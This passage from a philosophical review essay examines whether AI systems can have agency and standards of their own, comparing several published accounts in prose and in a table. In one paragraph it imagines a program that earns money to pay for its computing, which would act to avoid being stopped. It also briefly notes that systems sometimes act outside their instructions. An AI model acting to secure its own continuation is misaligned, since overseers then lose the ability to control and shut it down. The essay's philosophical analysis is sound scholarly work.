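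The change in individuality is smaller. Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. This is not quite true during reinforcement training, because the rewards for the system's outputs change its weights. During a long task, the system's notes also affect its later behaviour. But these effects don't amount to self-maintenance, and people still supply the hardware and electricity.

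Reward training does the least to change where the system's standards come from. The reward may come from human ratings, from tests that somebody wrote, or from another model that judges answers by a list of principles. In each case people decide, directly or indirectly, what earns reward. The coding system discovered for itself that running the program first is worthwhile, but the value of doing so depends on a reward that the system did not generate, as does the value of the key in the two-room game.

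A tool-using system can nevertheless satisfy something like the linking requirement. If an engineer asks for a faster program instead of a shorter one, the system will take different steps, so the standard in its instructions guides what it selects. It meets the requirement better than the receptor-driven bacterium, whose swimming does not depend on its need for food. But unlike the bacterium, the system does not generate a standard of its own and follows one derived from the engineer.

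Systems sometimes act outside their instructions, which shows that the instructions don't determine everything the systems do. This does not show that the systems generated the standards they followed, because those standards could have come from past rewards or patterns in human writing.

### The argument from precarious life

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, give a reason why having its own standards might affect what a machine can do. A machine that stores a million facts can't check them all to find the ones that are relevant now. An organism has less trouble with this because its needs already make some things matter to it.

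They argue that a machine with needs of its own would have to be adaptive and, under precarious conditions, autonomous in the organisational sense. They acknowledge that engineers have found it difficult to build a machine that physically produces itself, so they recommend building robots with self-sustaining habits instead.

Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe such robots using the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical framework. It describes a persisting system as acting to stay in the states it expects, as a fish stays in water. Free energy measures the mismatch between the sensory states the system expects and those it gets, so the system persists by keeping free energy low.

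This description is too broad to define agency. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can synchronise, and we can describe each as predicting the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore also require an agent to compare sequences of actions and select the one with the lowest *expected* free energy. This favours sequences that bring about preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned to find food in this way.

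Miguel Aguilera and others have objected that the mathematics of the free energy principle applies only to systems that interact symmetrically with their environments. If so, it can't describe interactional asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the principle is general enough to describe agents at least approximately, but they admit that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models they have in mind.

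Even if those models succeed, the calculation selects actions that suit a system's preferences, wherever those preferences come from. If a programmer wrote them, the standard is still derived from the programmer. Only the robot's habits could give the robot a standard of its own.

### Whether only living things qualify

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, are much more pessimistic about machine agency than Kiverstein and colleagues. They hold that minimal agency begins with cells, and exclude viruses because a virus can do nothing until it uses a host's machinery. When a machine appears to act, they attribute the agency to the people who made it.

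One difference between organisms and flames is that every organism comes from an earlier one, whereas a flame can start spontaneously. But requiring this history would exclude the swamp bacterium, which could starve like any other bacterium.

They also argue that living functions can't be separated from the particular materials that perform them. A hammer can be made from many materials, and the same software can run on different computers, but they think life depends on its particular proteins and membranes. This is probably true of how existing cells work, but it doesn't rule out self-maintaining systems made of other materials. Surgeons already replace heart valves with mechanical ones that do the same job.

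Soto and Sonnenschein then ask who would evaluate the success of an AI system's actions. If its creator does, the system's agency is only extrinsic. But a standard can apply without an evaluator, as it does to a starving bacterium.

Their best argument is that an AI system can't maintain itself or produce the hardware it runs on. Software might partly overcome this if a program had to sell its work to pay for its computing and stopped running when its money ran out. When funds were low, it would take on more work or move to cheaper computers. Its activity would then be precarious, and the risk of stopping would guide which actions it selected.

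One could object that the program's file would survive, so somebody could restart it exactly as it was, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. This objection is strong if a physical body must maintain itself, but weaker if a self-maintaining pattern of activity is enough. Barandiaran and his co-authors allow this for habits, which a person can also resume after a break. The argument from precarious life therefore gives a good reason to think that a model which just waits for prompts has no standards of its own, but it does not show that machines can never have them.

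### Commitment as an alternative to precariousness

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) asks when a system is committed to a norm, and his answer doesn't mention self-maintenance. He wants to know when we can hold an AI system accountable, which requires more than minimal agency. But he also thinks a system must be capable of commitments to be autonomous in the original sense of giving itself laws.

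Obeying a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being committed to it. A woman committed to honesty may tell a lie, recognise that she was wrong and try to do better, while a machine might conform to a norm only because its training rewarded the right words. Looking for beliefs inside the machine is not yet a reliable way to distinguish commitment from conformity. Fleig-Goldstein cites research showing that methods which seem to detect a language model's beliefs can fail when someone adds "not" to the sentences.

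He proposes a test of behaviour instead. A system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards it, meaning that when its own limits change, it changes its way of thinking to keep doing as well as those limits allow. For example, a driver who notices that she is tired may slow down, leave a longer gap and avoid complicated routes. A driver who carries on as usual when tired may have obeyed every rule when fresh, but he is less committed to safety. A commitment is stronger if it survives more kinds of limitation.

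One could test a language model this way by cutting its reasoning time and checking whether it keeps the steps that matter most to its goal. Keeping them would be good evidence that the goal governs its behaviour. It would also suggest that the goal no longer depends on the person who supplied it, since the model might continue to pursue the goal even if that person changed her mind. The model would then resemble the woman who learned honesty from her parents.

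The test of commitment may be too easy to pass. A chess program that searches less deeply when its clock is low seems to have some commitment to winning, but most people would say that this goal is robust and *derived*. Commitment explains how firmly a standard governs a system, but showing that the system generated the standard requires a further argument.

### Agency as a profile of capacities

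Chai and Railton avoid the demand for own standards by treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. They list seven capacities:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- selecting behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria
- planning and monitoring oneself
- learning when results differ from expectations
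- exercising the other six without outside control

On this account, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle is a simple agent, and so is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand is not an agent, even if the current carries it along the same path as the larva.

The account requires goals but doesn't specify where they must come from. Chai and Railton observe that agents in nature revise even their final goals, so agency doesn't require outsiders to set them. They think this flexibility helps organisms cope with changing circumstances, but don't make it a condition of agency.

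AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is an example of how learning can increase independence. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. It learned to evaluate positions for itself and made moves that no human had taught it, but it did not generate the standard of winning.

Chai and Railton's account is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't refute the own-standards condition. Someone who accepts that condition can agree with them about all seven of the vacuum cleaner's capacities and still say that it fails only by its owner's standards. Chai and Railton could reply that the word "agent" is useful without the extra condition.

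We can compare the accounts by what they imply about three kinds of system. Some entries are inferences, because not every author discusses all three.

| Account | Model trained only to predict text | Tool-using system trained by reward | Machine that maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No, though it is more of a source of its behaviour | Perhaps, if its own norms guided its behaviour |
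| Butlin | No | Yes, if its training was sensitive to what its outputs led to | Only if it also learned in this way |
| Martela | Unclear, since his examples add memory and planning | Yes, if explaining it requires goals, alternatives and control | Yes, on the same terms |
| Keshet, on responsible agency | No | No | Only if it could also commit itself to its actions |
| Kiverstein and colleagues | No | No, unless it had self-sustaining habits | Yes, if it was also adaptive |
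| Soto and Sonnenschein | No | No | Unlikely ever to exist |
| Fleig-Goldstein, on accountable agency | Only if it passes his test | Only if it passes his test | Only if it passes his test |
| Chai and Railton | Hardly, since it only makes predictions | Yes | Yes, to the extent that it had the seven capacities |

### Agency and moral status

A system could be an agent without its interests mattering morally. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung describes a system's agency as a profile with five dimensions: pursuing goals, autonomy, affecting the world directly, planning for the long term and acting for reasons. He suggests, more speculatively, that his account may help answer whether and how agency contributes to the moral status of nonhuman beings. If it does, which dimensions a system has may matter a great deal, and a minimal agent might have very little of most of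 them. Fleig-Goldstein cites a 2024 proposal by Robert Long and colleagues that one main route to moral consideration for AI systems is "robust agency", the pursuit of goals through states like beliefs and desires. A bacterium or a simple learning program could meet the conditions for minimal agency without any such states.
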